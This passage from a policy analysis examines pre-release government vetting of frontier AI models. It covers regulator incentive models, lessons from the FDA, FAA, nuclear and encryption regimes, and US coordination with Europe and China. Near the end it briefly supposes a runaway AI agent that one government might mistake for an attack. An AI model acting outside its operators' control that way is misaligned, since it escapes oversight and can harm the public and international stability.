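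|---|---|---|
| 1.2 for catching an unsafe company | −1 | 0 |
| 1.2 for everyone, but the government takes it back if the regulator misses an unsafe company | 0.2 | 0 |

These profits are based on the assumption that companies behave well under a good regulator and badly under a poor one. The bounty in the first row fails because a good regulator deters the behaviour it would have been paid for catching. The second scheme pays regulators for deterrence, so good ones survive. It works only if the government later finds out what a regulator missed, so the government still has to do some monitoring. The FRONTIER Act's threat to revoke an auditor's licence follows the same logic.

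In this model, better detection helps only up to a point. Companies' behaviour is closest to what society would want when a good regulator catches about 60% of unsafe companies. Above that rate, companies become cautious even where the danger is so small that society would prefer them to move faster. The exact figure depends on the assumptions, but a vetting body faces the same tradeoff between mistaken clearances and mistaken holds.

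Newer models broadly agree about incentives. In *Trust or Check?* (2026), users deal repeatedly with the same developer and choose how often to check its product. Strong punishment makes safe development worthwhile in the long run, while weak enforcement lets unsafe developers persist or even take over. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026), developers instead pay a fee to enter the market, and they decide whether entering is worthwhile based on how they expect the regulator to treat their evidence. Such a rule assumes that developers respond rationally. It doesn't physically stop anyone from releasing a model, and a developer may still try to get around it by combining its evidence in certain ways.

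### How have earlier regimes failed?

**Legal authority** has to survive a lawsuit. In 1996 the FDA claimed that existing law let it regulate tobacco. The Supreme Court rejected the claim in 2000, and Congress didn't grant the power until 2009. An AI licence could also be challenged on free-speech grounds. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) argues that restricting access to a model or its open release would be a prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking, which American courts rarely accept. A statute limited to a few grave dangers would probably fare better.

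Published criteria and equal treatment depend on each other, because outsiders need to know the rule to judge whether officials favoured someone. In early nineteenth-century New York, each new bank needed its own charter from the legislature, and politicians gave them to their allies. A law of 1838 let anyone who met published conditions open a bank, and other states copied it. There also need to be limits on what officials can add to the criteria later. *Washington Doesn’t Need Beijing’s AI Playbook* (Loesel, 2026) describes how China's registry of algorithms began as a light requirement that companies met after launching a product, and how regulators then started to withhold approval until a model's answers satisfied them politically. Loesel opposes government vetting, but the Chinese case is a fair warning that a filing requirement can turn into a power to block models.

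Capacity matters because a regulator that can't meet its deadlines either delays safe products or stops examining products properly. In the 1980s the FDA often took more than two years to review a drug, and in 1988 AIDS activists protested at its headquarters. In 1992 Congress let the agency charge companies fees in return for committing to review deadlines. It hired more reviewers, and approvals became much faster. Research on the deadlines found that drugs approved just before them later had more safety problems. But the FDA's review system would probably have fared worse without the reform, since patients who were dying while they waited had every reason to want the system abolished.

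**When approval becomes a formality.** The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017 after delegating much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees. Late in development, Boeing gave more power to a flight-control system that could push the plane's nose down, and the FAA staff who decided on pilot training did not learn of the change. The system played a central part in two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people. Delegation made some sense because Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft far better than officials did, but the FAA could no longer tell when it needed to check the work itself. An AI regulator could easily end up in the same position, because developers have most of the expertise.

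**When approval nearly stops.** After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission did not authorise the construction of another new power reactor until 2012. Licensing was only part of the reason. Orders had already collapsed, borrowing was expensive, and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than utilities had expected. But new safety requirements forced owners to redesign half-built plants, and owners needed one licence to build a reactor and another to run it, so a company could spend billions before learning whether it could operate the plant. The Shoreham plant on Long Island was finished but never sold power commercially, largely because local and state officials refused to help plan for an evacuation. Later rules allowed a single licence to cover both construction and operation.

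The lesson for AI is that regulators should settle the standard before a developer trains a model, and change it afterwards only if officials discover a new danger. A developer that learns the standard only at launch is in much the same position as the owner of the Shoreham nuclear plant, though a classifier usually costs less to fix than a reactor. The nuclear regime also shows that a stable regime can still fail, because its law stayed in force while almost nobody built anything under it.

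Licensing thresholds have to change as models become more capable. In 1999, US export limits intended for supercomputers briefly covered Apple's Power Mac G4, an ordinary desktop computer, before the government raised them. A fixed AI threshold would become outdated even faster, and could both cover commonplace models and miss small ones like o1-mini.

American controls on encryption failed because they lacked effective **coverage of foreign and freely available products**. In the 1990s the government treated strong encryption software as a weapon for export purposes, so American companies sold weaker versions abroad. But foreign companies sold strong encryption, and people could download PGP, a free American program, from the internet. The controls cost American companies sales without keeping the software from anyone determined to get it, and officials gave up most of them in 2000. A licence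 that covers only closed American models is open to the same complaint.

### Why drug approval lasted

The American system of drug approval has survived since 1962 in large part because of thalidomide. Until 1962, a company could sell a new drug once a waiting period had passed, unless the FDA objected. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept asking for better evidence on thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. The company seeking to sell it in the United States was still waiting when doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects, which affected roughly 10,000 children worldwide. Congress then required companies to prove that a drug worked and to get the FDA's explicit approval before selling it.

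Americans could see what Kelsey's hold had prevented because other countries had released the drug. Few vetting decisions allow this comparison. When a government holds back an AI model everywhere at once, nobody can make it, and even a correct hold looks like needless delay. A regulator could partly make up for this by publishing what its testers found and what the developer fixed, once the details are no longer dangerous.

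The system has since survived criticism both for being too slow and for being too lax, including the anger of AIDS patients at its delays and the scandal over Vioxx, a drug it should have stopped. Each time, Congress or the agency changed the procedure but kept the veto. Companies have also had reasons to stay in the system. Approval brings in customers, and a company with more drugs in development will need the FDA again.

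### How does the American arrangement compare?

| Condition | Met? | State of affairs in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | Mostly not | An order sets up a voluntary review; specialists dispute the use of export controls |
| Published criteria | No | Officials have shown the framework to companies but not published it |
| Equal treatment | Nobody can tell | No public record of applications and decisions |
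| Capacity | Partly | Quick reviews so far, but a small testing budget |
| Tolerable error rates | Unknown | No target for either mistaken holds or mistaken clearances |
| Moving thresholds | Yes | Officials can update the benchmark without a new law |
| Foreign and open-weight models | No | The framework covers closed models |

The framework's one clear strength is its flexibility, which comes from the same secrecy that causes most of its problems. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer about its secretive frontier AI framework* suggests that officials keep their attack tests classified but publish a threshold of computing power or capability, and update it as models improve. This would preserve the flexibility and reduce some of the problems, because developers would at least know whether they faced a review.

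Companies have a harder time knowing how to pass. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) says that nobody, apparently including the administration, knows the requirements for approval. Saif Khan, a former technology adviser to the Biden administration, blames a lack of preparation. PYMNTS quotes him as saying that officials had hired none of the experts they needed and were running an "almost vibes-based system". Both comments date from around the time of the GPT-5.6 preview, before the framework was finished, so officials may have clearer standards now. If they do, only the companies briefed in August are likely to know them.

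V in the compliance condition is mostly goodwill. A source told Axios, in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), that the framework relies on companies that want to be in the government's "good graces". Goodwill is an unreliable benefit, since Anthropic had cooperated before Fable 5 launched and lost the model anyway. If developers came to value goodwill at zero, the first row of the earlier table would fall from 35 to 25, and a developer with costs of 30 would stop complying. Officials would then have to rely on threats.

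The arrangement has already been through one shock of this kind. Many specialists thought the June order was a mistake, yet OpenAI accepted limits on GPT-5.6 two weeks later, and six companies signed the White House Accord in September. Developers will evidently tolerate the arrangement, but their compliance does not show that they prefer it, because they may be complying only for fear that leaving would bring an export order.

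A change of administration would be a harder test. Loesel recalls that President Trump, within hours of taking office, rescinded a Biden order that made developers share safety test results. Sixteen months later, the Trump administration was considering a review that Loesel found remarkably similar. The next president could drop the June order just as quickly, or keep it and ask developers for different things. The Center for American Progress worries that officials could secretly demand changes to what a model says, or hold one company's model while clearing a competitor's in which the president's family had invested. It wants a law that allows temporary restrictions but requires disclosure and judicial review, with a possible override by Congress. Loesel would keep testing voluntary. Loesel, a conservative critic, and the liberal Center for American Progress fear the same abuse, which suggests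 that whichever party is out of power would have a reason to support legal limits.

An accident involving a cleared model might do the most damage. Officials could not point to a standard the model had met, and the developer could not show that it had followed one. The public would probably conclude that the review was worthless or corrupt, even if officials had made a sensible decision on the evidence they had.

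The accord doesn't fill these gaps, but *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and that the text allows for its measures to become law one day. Those meetings could produce the first draft of published criteria, although smaller companies would also need to take part for the criteria to be fair.

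Officials could also raise q without inspecting any more launches. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation that would make developers reveal how they use AI to build new models. These disclosures would cover some of the work inside companies that outsiders can't currently see. The proposal came while a task force under Jay Clayton was shaping the government's relationship with developers, so the administration may not have settled on its present approach.

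### Coordination with Europe and China

Coordination with the EU could make compliance cheaper. If European and American requirements each added 10 to a developer's testing costs, and each side accepted the other's test results, K would fall by 10. In the earlier example, that restores compliance just as well as cutting false positives. The two sides would not need the same law. The EU could keep its power to recall models and the US its voluntary review, while both used the same test results on cyberattacks or pathogens.

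National regulators should probably still make their own decisions, however. After the second 737 MAX crash, China grounded the aircraft first, and European regulators followed before the United States did. European officials then carried out their own review before letting it fly again, although they normally accept much of the FAA's work. Independent regulators can catch each other's mistakes, and when their decisions differ, as with thalidomide, everyone can see what a hold achieved. American secrecy may make it difficult even to share results. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists as unknown whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, a developer might have to choose between the American review and testing by an allied institute.

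In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei proposed going further in three steps. The first is to place outside evaluators inside each company, which Anthropic promised to do unilaterally. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with help from governments because some agreements between competitors raise legal difficulties. The third step would be coordination with authoritarian governments, as far as it could be verified. The first step makes the others more credible, since a company is more likely to slow down if it can check that its rivals have too.

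The United States and China have made a much smaller start. Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* that, after a summit in September, the two countries agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November. The channel could stop one government from mistaking a runaway AI agent for a deliberate attack, but it doesn't oblige either country to test a model or hold one back.

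A narrow agreement on open-weight models might be the most realistic next step. Both governments could promise to have such models tested for help with cyberattacks and pathogens before publication, since criminals in either country can use whatever the other's companies release. Limits on training are hard to verify because the work happens inside data centres. But anyone can download and test a published model, as Britain's AI Security Institute did with Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the chance of detecting a breach would be high. Penalising a breach would be difficult, because nobody could recall the model and each government would have to punish one of its own leading companies for a danger its rival had pointed out.
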